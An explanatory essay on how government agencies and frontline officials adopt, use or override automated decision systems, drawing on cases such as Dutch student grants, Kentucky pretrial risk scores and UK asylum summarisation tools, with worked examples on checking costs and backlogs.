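# Why public officials adopt or avoid automated decision systems

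## What is being chosen, and by whom

Government agencies decide very large numbers of individual cases, such as whether a family receives a benefit, whether a defendant waits for trial at home, or whether a builder gets a permit. An automated decision system is software that makes such an administrative decision or gives an official a score, prediction or recommendation for making one. In a manual process, an official reads and judges the case without such output. Much government software is decision support, meaning that its output informs an official who formally makes the decision. It is hard to tell from outside whether officials welcome such software, partly because "using the system" covers several choices that different people make.

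Official definitions of automated decision systems are broad. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in the US Congress, covers any computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" (quoted in Albright 2025, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*). The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers everything from simple rules to generative AI, including a score or summary that an officer merely sees before deciding. The Canadian test is whether the software assists or replaces human judgement, so a program that turns away applicants under 18 falls outside the directive if a regulation plainly sets that age. Researchers in public administration have been less strict, and some of their best-known cases are systems that do little more than apply statutory rules.

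### Fixed rules, predictive scores and generative assistants

A fixed-rule system applies conditions that people wrote in advance. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes one example, Dutch child benefit, from birth to payment. Parents register the birth with their municipality, and the record passes to the Social Insurance Bank, which pays the benefit. The bank's software prepares an application for the parents to check. In 2014 the software decided 77% of applications. Civil servants decided the rest, which carried a fraud flag or involved international circumstances that the database did not cover. The software adjusts the amount when the child turns 6 or 12, and the parents receive a decision only if they ask for one.

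A predictive score estimates something that nobody yet knows. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the score that Kentucky used from March 2011 to July 2013 to estimate the risk that a defendant would miss court or face a new arrest before trial. It added up points from twelve yes-or-no questions. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points. Lacking a verified and settled local address, having earlier misdemeanour convictions, and having a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2 each. A defendant with all four scored 13, the top of the "moderate" band, which began at 6. Having no verified means of support added 1 more point and moved that defendant into the "high" band. Judges saw only the band, so they could not distinguish a defendant who scored 6 from one who scored 13.

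Calculating the Kentucky score is no harder than calculating child benefit, but the score is a guess about future conduct, while child benefit software works out what the law already grants. Other predictive systems are far more complex. COMPAS, a commercial product for US courts, has hundreds of inputs and a machine-learning model that Albright describes as a black box. Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, classifies systems differently, separating tools that follow human instructions from AI tools, which learn from data how to reach a goal. Under this distinction, the Kentucky checklist is a rule-based tool and COMPAS is AI, although both predict.

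Generative assistants write text for the official to read. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two that the Home Office built for staff who decide UK asylum claims. Asylum Case Summarisation uses a large language model to condense interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. Asylum Policy Search finds and summarises official notes on conditions in the claimant's country. The Home Office designed both so that staff cannot decide a claim with the tool alone.

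### One student grant, four arrangements

Most of this output goes to frontline officials, the public employees who decide individual cases. Researchers call them "street-level bureaucrats", a term from the political scientist Michael Lipsky, whose 1980 book treated welfare workers and police officers as policymakers in their own right. They have this role because they have discretion, the room that rules leave an official to decide a case one way or another. Some discretion is unavoidable. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) draw on Lipsky and Herbert Simon to argue that no agency can write instructions for every case its staff will meet, so somebody has to interpret the rules.

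Albright sorts decision-making into four arrangements, from least to most reliant on algorithms: no algorithmic information, predictions only, predictions with recommendations, and rules that dictate the outcome. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe how the handling of Dutch student grant applications moved through most of these arrangements in about twenty years.

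Without algorithmic information, an official relies on the file and any other information available. Until the mid-1960s, officials at the State Student Grants Department judged for themselves whether a student was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant, and how much to pay. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes telephoned students to ask how they were doing. They also gave some women less than men, reasoning that a woman could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for an education. The department's first computers did not change how officials made these decisions, because they stored records and printed letters but produced no information about who should get a grant or how much.

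The Dutch agency did not use a predictions-only arrangement, in which the official would have received an estimate, say a 30% chance that the parents had understated their income, and no advice about what to do with it. Given the same estimate, one official might have asked for more documents and another might have paid.

By the early 1980s, computers were recommending decisions to officials. Officials could accept or reject these recommendations, but Bovens and Zouridis write that in practice they "merely pressed a button". The match with Albright's scheme is loose because these computers applied rules and made no predictions. Officials were still in the position Albright has in mind, since they were shown a proposed outcome and had the formal power to refuse it.

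From 1986, under a new Student Finance Act, rules determined the outcome of each application. Staff typed in the forms, and the computer made the decision and printed it. A person assessed the application only if the student filed an objection.

Albright is mainly concerned with the difference between a prediction and a recommendation, which people often both call an "algorithm". To turn a prediction into a recommendation, someone has to decide which action suits each level of risk, so the same predictions are compatible with many different recommendations. Kentucky's judges already had the risk bands before June 2011, when the state legislature added a recommendation against money bail, a sum posted before release, for anyone at low or moderate risk. The legislature could have limited the recommendation to the low band without changing the score. Albright found that adding the recommendation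 changed judges' bail decisions.

Generative assistants do not fit this scheme well. A summary of an asylum interview contains neither a forecast nor a proposed outcome, so the closest match is the predictions-only arrangement, in which the official receives information without advice. But what the summary omits may affect what the official looks for in the transcript.

### Where the discretion goes

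Bovens and Zouridis used the student grants and a parallel history of Dutch traffic fines to argue more generally that computerisation moves discretion from caseworkers to the people who design the system. Once a computer prints decisions from templates, the agency needs fixed categories of decision. Those categories determine which facts count, and the agency can then standardise the form that collects them. Each step leads to the next and leaves the caseworker less to judge. They called the end state a "system-level bureaucracy". In the "screen-level" stage before it, officials still deal with cases, but only through the computer.

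Automating Dutch traffic fines removed discretion that police officers and prosecutors had used in individual cases. Before 1990, an officer who stopped a speeding driver could give a warning instead of a fine, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver proved that a road sign had been missing. Under the system introduced that year, a camera recorded the licence plate and a computer issued a fixed penalty, which stayed the same even if a sign had been missing.

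System designers, legal staff and IT experts still had to decide what the law meant. They chose the definitions, made vague terms precise and turned statutes into decision trees. Those who programmed the Student Finance Act, for instance, settled on a reading of the travel expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. A caseworker's misreading affects only some files, but the same misreading in software affects every student to whom the rule applies, and no official in the process has the job of noticing it.

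Bovens and Zouridis limited the claim to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under detailed law, and left open whether it would hold for teaching, nursing or policing. Statutes with an if/then structure are well suited to programming, but those that require an official to weigh several interests are hard to program. Bovens and Zouridis did not think size and suitable law were enough. The change also needed a coalition of legal experts and system designers, backed by efficiency-minded managers, so people inside an agency bring it about.

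In later work, Zouridis and colleagues accept that in legally complex fields, officials who still enter the data can shape the result through what they enter. They also cite Jorna and Wagenaar, who hold that front-line discretion is concealed and has not moved. People who design predictive scores also make policy. In Kentucky, they included whoever gave a pending case seven points and a violent record one point, and the legislature, which tied release to the score bands. With generative systems, people outside government make some of the design choices, since, as Schmitz and Bryson observe, a small number of global providers now supply general-purpose models.

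### Adoption, use and the decision in a single case

Saying that an agency "uses" an automated decision system can refer to three different choices. Adoption is the agency's decision to introduce the system. Use is whether an official opens the output, reads it and takes it into account at work. The third choice is whether the official follows the output in an individual case or departs from it, which is called an override. Different people make these choices, often years apart, and a high figure for one is weak evidence about the others.

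Suppose a welfare agency installs a system in all its offices that recommends whether to approve or refuse each claim. Officials write down their own assessment before they open the recommendation, and in one month they open it for 900 of 1,000 claims. The recommendation matches the official's assessment in 700 of those cases and differs in 200. Officials switch to the recommendation in 20 of the 200. The agency has fully adopted the system and officials use it for 90% of claims, but they follow it in only one in ten of the cases where it differs from their own assessment. An auditor who compared only final decisions with recommendations would find a match in 720 of the 900 cases, or 80%, and could easily mistake that for deference.

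The minister Norris stated in *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, that the summarisation tool for British asylum cases became operational on 27 April 2026. By October the campaign organisation Open Rights Group had reported, in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026), that the Home Office used both asylum tools in every decision. This does not show how far a summary sways the decision to grant or refuse asylum. The tool does not propose a decision, and according to Norris staff must still read all the evidence before they decide.

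Counts of overrides miss workarounds, in which an official gets a different result without a formal override. An official who dislikes the result the system is going to produce may be able to change it by entering something different in the income or household field. The agency's records then look as if the official agreed with the system.

### Preference or the only workable option

Automation bias means giving a system's output more weight than its accuracy deserves, and algorithm aversion means giving it less. Snow applies the terms to behaviour, calling it bias to defer to the tool and aversion to ignore it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of national security decisions, also takes the algorithm's reliability into account in defining them. An official who accepts every recommendation from a system that outperforms any colleague, and who has no means of spotting its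 rare mistakes, shows no bias. Ignoring a score that is no better than a coin toss is not aversion either. A high acceptance rate therefore cannot show automation bias without a measure of the system's accuracy.

Both terms also assume that the official could have acted otherwise. A person's choice set is the options they could actually have taken, given the rules, time, cost and software. It is often smaller than the set of options available on paper. If an official has fifteen minutes for a claim and reading the file properly takes forty, the manual process is not a real option, even where the law requires human review. If the software requires someone to open the recommendation before a case can be closed, opening it is not evidence of what the official thinks of it.

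Agencies, too, can choose only from the options available to them. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reported the view of an IT official at the US Agriculture Department that staff cuts had made it unworkable to keep a "human in the loop", a person who checks or approves what the software produces. In a list of agencies with unsupervised AI, a department that gave up such checks because of staff cuts would look the same as one that had tested its software and come to trust it.

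Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from what people choose in practice, from stated preferences, which people report in surveys or hypothetical tasks. A choice reveals a preference only if the person had a workable alternative. Usage figures for an automated decision system are therefore weak evidence of what officials prefer until we know whether they could have worked without it. The Dutch grants officers of the early 1980s pressed a button to accept the computer's proposals. An officer who thought the proposals sound would have left the same record as one who had no time to rework them.

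## How agencies decide to adopt a system and set the options for staff

Other people decide what the software predicts, which cases it covers and whether staff can close a case without it before a frontline official sees a recommendation. Many of them work on budgets, contracts or staffing plans and never meet an applicant. Adoption often starts with a backlog, a budget cut or an instruction from politicians. The agency then buys or builds a system, tests it in a pilot and writes rules for its staff. Agencies skip some of these steps or take them in another order, and sometimes they end up with software that nobody decided to adopt.

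### Backlogs, budgets and instructions

Heavy workload is a common official reason for adoption. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 entries in a register of AI systems in Canadian government departments, which the Government of Canada published in November 2025. Departments repeatedly wrote that a system was for "reducing workload" or "managing backlogs". Das and colleagues read this as a response to staff shortages and chronic work pressure. But the departments describe their own systems, so the reasons they publish may not be the ones that persuaded them to adopt.

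Few governments check whether AI systems produce the promised savings. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed its members about 2023 and 2024 but had no data from Germany or the United States. *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that half the countries said evidence of potential efficiency or cost savings informed their adoption decisions. Only 10 of 36 reported measuring any impact of AI once it was in use.

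Agencies with the most staff report by far the most AI, so a backlog cannot be the whole explanation for adoption. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses in US federal agencies' 2025 inventories. Agencies with at least 15,000 employees reported an average of 211 uses each, while those with fewer than 1,000 reported five. Some of the gap reflects different missions, but small agencies may also lack the people and money to experiment. The European Commission's *AI adoption in the public sector* (2024), which surveyed 574 public managers in seven EU countries, similarly identifies strong expertise and organisational factors as the main contributors to adoption. An overloaded office without technical staff may therefore keep its manual process because nobody there could run an automated one.

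Political instructions, by contrast, encourage adoption. In 2020 an executive order from President Trump required US federal agencies to list their uses of AI and to experiment with more. President Biden added risk assessments and a hiring drive, and the second Trump administration kept much of that structure while urging faster adoption. Agencies reported five times as many uses in 2025 as in 2023, although clearer reporting rules account for part of the rise. Brookings also interviewed current and former federal technologists, and found that White House directives had often made it safer for them to innovate. Such directives thus give more freedom to managers who already wanted to try something, but may leave their caseworkers with less. Legislatures sometimes set the rules for using a system themselves, as Kentucky's did when it attached a recommendation to the risk bands judges use.

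The budget calendar makes these early decisions hard to revise. US agencies begin preparing a budget a year and a half before the fiscal year starts, so they have to forecast what AI will be able to do. Tangi, Rodriguez Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing AI adoption in EU public administrations*, advise governments to assess real needs before they apply AI. The advice matters to frontline staff because a department might be able to reduce a backlog in other ways, such as hiring more caseworkers or shortening a form. Once the department has committed its money to software, it has to fund those alternatives from whatever is left.

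### Who can stop a project

Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, interviewed 16 people who shape such decisions in three US agencies. Six were agency leaders, six built or evaluated AI tools, two led frontline teams and two were frontline workers. Three of the 19 agencies the researchers had identified as suitable took part, so the sample probably favours agencies that were comfortable discussing the subject. Most interviewees wanted their agency to use more AI.

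Even so, they described divided agencies in which one senior person could end a project. A manager of AI developers recalled a tool that scored reports of possible child maltreatment to help staff decide which ones to investigate. The agency built it but never deployed it, because a director objected. She belonged to a minority and had been a teenage parent, and child services had once received a call about her family. She assumed that the algorithm would not have helped her. The manager thought that she was mistaken and that the tool would have rated her family as very low risk. Because of her objection, the screening staff never got to choose between the score and their own reading of a report.

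The same power can let a project go ahead despite objections. One member of a research team had warned colleagues for years that the agency chose outcomes that mattered to itself, such as federal performance targets, over those that mattered to the families it served. This person told the researchers that "people are tired of me saying" it.

Kawakami and colleagues traced the outside pressure on these agencies to vendors, courts and federal guidance. Lawyers had advised some developers not to build a new tool because its output might become evidence against the agency in a lawsuit. One agency leader avoided the lawyers, complaining that they looked only at risks and not at benefits to families. Federal guidance was more welcome in one city, where officials drew on a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology in designing the tests they ran before deployment. But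 the guidance relied on jobs that the city did not have, such as an auditor of algorithms.

### Buying the software

An agency that buys a system can be unable to find out how it works. In the city that Kawakami and colleagues studied, a council member noticed that an AI tool for rating road conditions was steering investment towards some of the wealthiest neighbourhoods. The city asked the vendor to explain, but the vendor refused, saying the information was proprietary. Officials there now saw drafting the contract as the time to secure such access, but it is hard to list what to ask for before the product exists. They also feared that strict terms would lead a vendor to sell to another customer instead.

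Some AI reaches agencies without a purchase. The city's officials said that vendors of older subscription software often added AI features in routine updates, without telling the city government or the people using the product. When this happens, nobody has decided to adopt the AI, and a caseworker may be looking at a prediction without knowing that it is one. One official had started a project to find out where departments were already using AI.

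Vendors are involved more often in US federal projects that reach everyday use than in those at earlier stages. Brookings found that contractors had a part in 72% of fully deployed projects, while projects not yet deployed were split roughly evenly between contractors and in-house teams. Most inventory entries do not state who developed the system, so these shares rest on the minority that do. Brookings suggests that newer projects may rely more on in-house skill, or that agencies may be able to build a prototype but need a vendor to scale it up. In Canada's register, 43% of systems were developed in-house and 38% by outside vendors, and Microsoft alone accounts for 46 systems.

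Agencies also adopt systems from one another. Several Canadian departments have adopted or adapted CANChat, a chatbot from the country's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator. Copying saves money, but staff in the second department get a product whose main design choices were made for the first. The US officials wanted agencies to share ratings of vendors, so that one city could learn from another's bad experience. The OECD found that only 21 of 36 countries provided central support for procuring AI.

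### Pilots that come late

Frontline staff who join a project at the pilot stage arrive after the most important decisions, although they may seem to be in time to say no. The frontline workers and leaders whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed had no say in what the model should predict or in whether staff would be free to depart from it. The OECD (2025) reported that many government AI initiatives never got past the pilot stage, and nearly 60% of the US federal uses with a known status were in a pilot or earlier.

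They also doubted that the pilots collected honest opinions. One worker said that colleagues ran the tool as asked without really evaluating it, perhaps because they did not want to insult the developers, had no time, or could not tell what feedback the developers wanted. A manager who counted completed runs in such a pilot would see full participation and conclude that staff were content.

Leaders and developers spoke of "convincing" frontline workers. They attributed the resistance to a lack of technical knowledge or a fear that software would replace people, and were frustrated that reassurance did not work. The frontline workers had a more practical complaint about data entry. One was tired of hearing that staff only had to push a button, when somebody first had to enter the data consistently in every case. A researcher at another agency had flagged the same extra work. Colleagues there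 suggested filling in the fields automatically, but the development team could not do this because it did not control the data entry system.

Swedish researchers have found a similar problem after deployment. *Front-Line Public Servants' Values and Perceptions of Process Automation in Administrative Decision-Making* (Huynh, 2025) cites studies in which caseworkers had to monitor automated processes and step in when something failed. Managers had thought about this work too late, and it usually surprised the caseworkers. It replaced their old task, but it was not among the options when the agency asked for opinions.

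Some European administrations try out AI before they deploy it. *The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations* (Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues, 2026) describes Copenhagen, which gives municipal employees a secure environment for testing AI before the city commits to it, and Helsinki, where 860 employees took part in a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Such general-purpose assistants are easier to try and abandon than a risk score that an agency has built into its case management software.

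In the OECD survey, 14 of 36 countries required a risk assessment before deployment and 11 carried out audits afterwards. Training programmes existed in 32 countries, but only 13 offered training on using AI in public services. A caseworker can therefore complete the official training without being told what to do when a system's output looks wrong for the person they are helping.

### What managers want, and what employees accept

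*Exploring Public Sector Managers' Motivations in Deploying Decision Support Tools* examined two tools that New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development had created for frontline decisions, relying mainly on interviews with senior managers. The managers appeared to want to support caseworkers' discretion rather than curtail it. Their aims were to improve clients' experience and lower long-term service costs. Software that proposes an outcome could also appeal to managers who want more control, because it leaves a record and they cannot watch every conversation between a caseworker and a client.

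This counts against the cruder versions of the control theory, but senior managers are unlikely to tell a researcher that they distrust their staff. Even if every manager involved sincerely wants caseworkers to remain free to decide, a tool for reducing long-term costs may draw caseworkers' attention to clients whose future costs look high.

*AI adoption in public administration*, an experiment published in *Government Information Quarterly*, measured how willing public sector managers were to implement AI in a range of internal management practices, and how willing employees without managerial duties were to accept it. Both groups were generally sceptical. They preferred AI in a supporting role to AI that made decisions or shared in making them, and they were more hesitant about using it in practices that call for interpersonal skills than in technical ones. Managers were slightly more willing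 to implement extensive AI than employees were to accept it, mainly in technical practices.

The gap is too small to describe managers as keen and staff as reluctant. It is also hard to interpret, because managers were asked about implementing a system and employees about accepting one, and the same person might answer differently in each role. The experiment also concerned internal management, and employees who would accept software for that purpose might feel differently about software that recommends withdrawing a family's benefit. They might object to it, or they might fear it less than software that assesses their own work.

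Surveys find plenty of interest in AI. For the report *Adopt, Innovate, Transform*, the British civil service union FDA and the think tank the Fabian Society surveyed more than 2,000 civil servants, and 72% said they had introduced AI to improve how their team worked or wanted to. The figure doesn't separate those who had introduced AI from those who only wanted to, and improving how a team works could mean anything from taking minutes to deciding claims. The result is compatible with the experiment's finding that people want AI as an assistant.

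### Rule-bound benefits and social services

The kind of work also affects which systems agencies adopt and how staff receive them. Huynh interviewed public servants in Estonian social welfare and compared those who handle benefits with those who provide social services. Benefit decisions mostly follow set criteria, such as income or residence, and draw on standardised data from linked state databases. Automated systems already support or partly carry out many eligibility checks. The officials liked this because cases moved faster, the rules applied equally to everyone and there were fewer human errors. They were open to more automation where the data were good and clients could cope with digital services, as long as a person still supervised it.

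Social services staff often work with vulnerable people whose situations are all different. Their software mainly gathers and presents information, while staff still assess, plan and talk to clients. They considered this level of automation about right and did not want much more. They worried about losing discretion and contact with clients, about accidentally doing harm, and about systems that cannot interpret tone of voice or gestures. But interviewees did propose chatbots for routine questions, image recognition for non-standard documents and automatic messages between agencies, which would reduce paperwork and leave judgement to staff.

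Both groups were broadly content with the amount of automation they already had. One explanation is that Estonian agencies automated only the work that suited automation. The OECD describes a similar pattern between countries, with faster uptake where data are available and processes are standardised. People also get used to the tools they have, and officials who disliked automated benefit checks may have moved to other work. Interviews at a single point in time cannot separate these explanations. A researcher would need to interview the same officials before and after their agency introduced a system.

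### How agencies describe triage

A large group of systems sort cases for officials, a task that falls between paying a benefit by rule and planning care for a family. Canada's register contains many of these systems. Employment and Social Development Canada has one that highlights "essential details" for officers who review applications to employ temporary foreign workers. Another identifies employment insurance cases in which a recalculation would not change the result. The border agency has one tool that gives low-value courier parcels a risk score and another that marks "pre-determined areas of concern" in security screening.

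Departments present these tools as help with prioritising, and according to the register, a trained person makes the final decision. But the ranking can take away much of an official's power to choose which cases to examine. For example, if an officer has time to open 40 out of 200 parcels and the software ranks them by risk, the officer may disagree with the ranking of any of those 40, but will probably never look at the parcel ranked 150th.

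The entries give the least detail on how staff are supposed to treat the ranking, which makes it hard to judge how much the officer has lost. Das and colleagues examined the border agency's Fuzzy Search, which draws on 28 banks of personal data to produce ranked matches and security flags. They found almost nothing on how officers review the flags, so a flag might be advice or might oblige the officer to search a traveller. The entries rarely cover how a department trains its staff to interpret outputs or recognise failures, and many do not mention uncertainty at all. About 86% of the systems are for government employees, who therefore have the most use for this information.

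No system named Chinook appears in the register, although the immigration department has used a widely criticized tool of that name in processing visas and permits. Das and colleagues could not tell whether the department had left it out or listed it under another name. Their study covers only what departments disclosed, so it cannot show how officers behave or whether training took place when an entry doesn't mention it.

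Canada still discloses more than most countries. Only 6 of the 36 countries in the OECD survey had an open register of algorithms. US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, but the wording of a definition can determine how much they have to explain. Under President Biden, agencies had to give details of systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting rights or safety. The Trump administration narrowed this to AI that serves as "the principal basis" for an outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across two years of inventories and found 32 that agencies had moved out of the category requiring more detail, including FBI software for triaging threats. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Agencies can nearly always say this about decision-support systems, because an official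 formally makes the decision. Among systems that stayed in the category and were in use, over 85% of entries lacked some of the required information about reducing risk.

### Permission, encouragement and compulsion

News that a government "is telling staff to use AI" may refer to permission, encouragement or compulsion. With permission, staff may use a tool and face no consequences if they don't. Encouragement adds pressure through ministers' speeches, training or targets, but staff can still refuse in practice. Under compulsion they cannot refuse, either because a rule requires the tool or because the agency has removed the means of working without it.

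In many announcements, governments allow staff to use an AI tool but do not order them to. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration deployed AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks, for all its employees. In the UK, *Introducing Ask DBT* (Revell, 2026) presents an AI tool that helps staff at the Department for Business and Trade find answers on its intranet.

Staff sometimes start using a tool before their agency approves it. In 31 interviews across eight European administrations, Mikalef and colleagues found that staff switched between official and commercial tools depending on which was more convenient. The researchers call unapproved use "shadow use". In an earlier survey, done by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at the beginning of 2024, 30% of public managers said they used ChatGPT or something similar at work, and another 44% planned to. Unapproved use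 is unusually good evidence that staff are willing to use these tools, since nobody told them to and some are taking a risk. However, it involves drafting and summarising much more than deciding cases.

Cautious policies in European countries have left many public servants without AI tools, Euronews (2026) reported. ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) presents a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, sponsored by Google, which sells AI to governments. Euronews put the share who use AI at 74%.

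Official encouragement to use AI has become more insistent. On 1 October 2026, Koopman (2026), in *AI minister updates guidance after 'don't thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants*, reported that Britain's AI minister had ordered changes to guidance that urged civil servants to limit their use of AI. The order bound only the people who write the guidance, but it removed a reason for everyone else to hold back. FedManager's *HHS Launches Sweeping AI Strategy as FDA Rolls Out Agentic AI Tools* describes a US health department strategy whose stated goals are to increase adoption, improve efficiency and cut costs. An adoption target can become close to compulsory for staff lower down if their manager has to report usage and starts asking who has not logged in.

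Outsiders can most easily tell that staff are formally required to use a system when the software makes the decision, as with Dutch student grants after 1986. This is harder to tell when the software only supports the decision. The Home Office uses its two AI tools in every asylum decision, which may be because a rule requires it or because the tools are popular and came built into the caseworking process.

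### Staff cuts at the Department for Business and Trade

Staff cuts can force people to use software even when no rule requires it. The argument over the UK's Department for Business and Trade, which advises British companies on exporting, among other things, is about whether this was happening there. In 2025 the department planned to shrink from 8,000 posts to 6,500. *DBT's plans for 1,500 job cuts and office closures dubbed 'irrational'* (Dunton, 2025) reports that the civil service union PCS accused it of "gambling on AI and other digital solutions" when it was unclear how these could replace the work of staff. PCS put the cut at 38% in the group that supports important business sectors and at 40% in the team that helps smaller companies to export.

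In *Department for Business and Trade*, a written answer to Parliament on 25 November, trade minister Bryant (2025) said that "we are not replacing staff with AI and digital technology", although the department was using AI tools to improve its services. In another answer that day, Bryant described a redesigned export service that "utilises technology to deliver more cost-effective and impactful support" to smaller exporters. Bryant also confirmed that staff reductions in export work would continue throughout 2026.

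These statements can all be true if the budget cuts came first. In the June 2025 Spending Review, the department and others promised to cut administration costs by 15% by 2029–30. Bryant told the *Financial Times* that the department had to lose a fifth of its staff by 2029 and would have to "achieve more with fewer people". By then the unions had been objecting for weeks, and Bectu's *Prospect and FDA raise concerns over job cuts* (2025) records a September letter about the scale and speed of the plan. The department announced a chatbot for exporters on its blog on 27 November, after the formal consultation on the cuts had closed. This order of events suggests that the budget determined the number of posts and that technology was part of the plan for coping with fewer people. Confidence in AI may still have made the cuts easier to accept, and the published statements include no test of whether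 the tools could do the departing advisers' work.

The dispute continued in July 2026, when *Technology cannot replace trust* (2026), a commentary in Civil Service World, attacked what it called an "AI-enabled" restructure and argued that reform must be done with staff, "not to them". Similar suspicions may slow adoption in the United States, where the administration has openly tied AI to cuts in the federal workforce. Brookings suggests this link may make employees more hesitant about tools that could otherwise relieve them of dull work.

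In August 2026 the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, as the department had become, described a new tool called Business Finder, which helps its advisers identify companies that might export. Advisers may well like the tool, but one who used to ask a colleague with twenty years in the industry will use it regardless once that colleague has left.

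## How speed and workload shape the choice

Officials who have more cases than they have time for have a reason to want software that shortens each case. The time saved depends largely on how carefully they check the software's output, and managers can count finished decisions far more easily than they can tell whether anyone checked them.

### What a check costs

Take an invented example. An official needs 30 minutes to decide a benefit claim manually. With an automated decision system, a decision takes 2 minutes, and a full check against the file takes another 20. If the official skips the check, 10% of decisions are wrong. With the check, 2% are wrong. A wrong decision that comes back to the office takes 60 minutes to correct. The expected time per claim is then:

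- with a full check, 2 + 20 + (0.02 × 60) = 23.2 minutes
- without a check, 2 + (0.10 × 60) = 8 minutes
- without a check, if errors never return to the office, 2 minutes

Leaving aside mistakes in manual decisions, using the system with full checks saves 6.8 minutes per claim. Skipping the checks saves another 15.2 minutes, so most of the available saving comes from not checking. In a 37-hour week spent entirely on claims, an official could decide 74 manually, about 96 using the system with full checks, or more than 270 using it without checks.

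The check takes more staff time than it saves. Checking 100 claims takes 2,000 minutes and prevents eight errors, or 250 minutes for each error prevented, while correcting an error afterwards takes 60. The check would save staff time only if a correction took more than 250 minutes, or if an equally good check took less than 4.8 minutes per claim. But this calculation leaves out the harm to claimants, such as a family that may miss its rent while it waits for a wrongful refusal to be corrected.

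The incentive is stronger still for the official deciding the claim, because the comparison is between 22 minutes and 2. The extra 20 minutes come out of today's work, while the correction arrives weeks later and may go to an appeals team. Some errors are never reported, because some people do not know that they can appeal and a claimant who received too much money has little reason to complain.

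Suppose this official has 30 claims to finish in a seven-hour day. Accepting all 30 proposed decisions takes an hour, and the remaining six allow 18 full checks or 12 minutes per claim. With 60 claims, accepting takes two hours, and the remaining five allow 15 full checks or five minutes per claim. The official may care about accuracy as much as before but fully check only a quarter of the claims instead of more than half. Polish job centre clerks, for example, often lacked the time to review the profiles that software had assigned to unemployed people.

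### A backlog changes the manual alternative

The 30 minutes in the example are the official's time. The applicant also waits for the official to reach the file, and this wait can be hundreds of times longer than the decision itself. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for the average time from a case's arrival to its decision:

W = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

In the formula W = 1/(capacity − arrivals), W is the average time a case takes in weeks, capacity is the number of cases an office can decide per week, and arrivals is the number of new cases per week. In an invented example, an office receives 19 cases a week and can decide 20, so the average case takes 1/(20 − 19), or one week. If the office raises its capacity to 24, the average falls to 1/(24 − 19), or a fifth of a week, which is one working day. This 20% increase in capacity cuts the average time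 by 80%.

The effect is so large because an office can clear the backlog from busy weeks only with its spare capacity. An office with room for one extra case a week needs about ten weeks to clear a backlog of ten cases, while an office with room for five needs two weeks.

The formula no longer applies when arrivals exceed capacity. An office that receives 21 cases a week and decides 20 adds about 52 cases to its backlog each year. As long as this continues, later applicants wait longer than earlier ones, so the wait never settles at a stable average.

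The formula assumes that cases arrive at random, independently of each other and at a steady average rate. Decision times are also assumed to vary randomly, with many short cases and a few very long ones. The formula further assumes that one official, or a team that works as one, takes the cases in order, that nobody withdraws, and that the office has been running long enough for the queue to settle. Most of these assumptions don't hold in real agencies. Claims surge after a factory closes, urgent cases are handled first, and managers pay for overtime when the backlog gets too large. The exact figures don't carry over to a real office, but waits also rise steeply near full capacity under much looser assumptions.

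A backlog changes what officials and applicants get when they choose manual review. An office with spare capacity can have someone read the file carefully this week, but in an overloaded office that may take four months, and everyone further back in the queue waits a little longer. If cases arrive faster than staff can process them, the agency cannot give everyone a timely manual decision. People who compare software with prompt, careful manual review may therefore be assuming an option the agency does not offer.

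Managers also have a reason to tolerate unchecked decisions, because this shortens the queue. If dropping full checks raises the office's capacity from 20 cases a week to 24, the average wait falls from a week to a day, and the improvement is visible in the agency's waiting times. Cases that return because of errors reduce this gain. If a tenth of the 19 weekly decisions come back and each takes as long as an ordinary case, arrivals rise to 20.9 a week and the average wait rises to about a third of a week, still far less than the original week. But if the agency then cuts posts until capacity is back at 20, arrivals exceed capacity and the backlog starts to grow.

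### What German civil servants chose in an experiment

This arithmetic gives officials a strong reason to value speed, but it is not what matters most to them when researchers ask them to choose between systems. *Why Do Civil Servants Delegate Empathic Engagement with Clients to Artificial Intelligence* (König and Weißmüller, 2025) reports a discrete choice experiment, a survey in which people choose repeatedly between options whose features the researchers vary at random. The 300 participants, all active German civil servants, produced 3,000 observations. König and Weißmüller registered the study's design in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

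One study tested how efficiency gains, features of the AI and organisational norms influenced officials' willingness to let AI handle client contact that commonly involves human empathy, such as counselling. Delegating this work could reduce an official's workload, but the client would get sympathy from a system that does not feel it. Efficiency gains and norms had some effect, but the AI's ability to serve clients well was clearly the most important factor.

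König and Weißmüller conclude that delegation has more to do with public service motivation, the wish to do good through public work, than with officials' desire to save effort. The study's design gives this some support because it varies several features at once, so respondents cannot easily tell which answer the researchers want. It also varies them randomly, so a preference for one feature does not simply reflect another that usually comes with it.

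But respondents may have given the answer they thought they should give. Civil servants know that clients are supposed to come first, and choosing the system that serves clients best takes no effort in a survey. In an office, acting on that preference might mean giving up a lunch break. Anonymity helps only partly, because people also like to think well of themselves.

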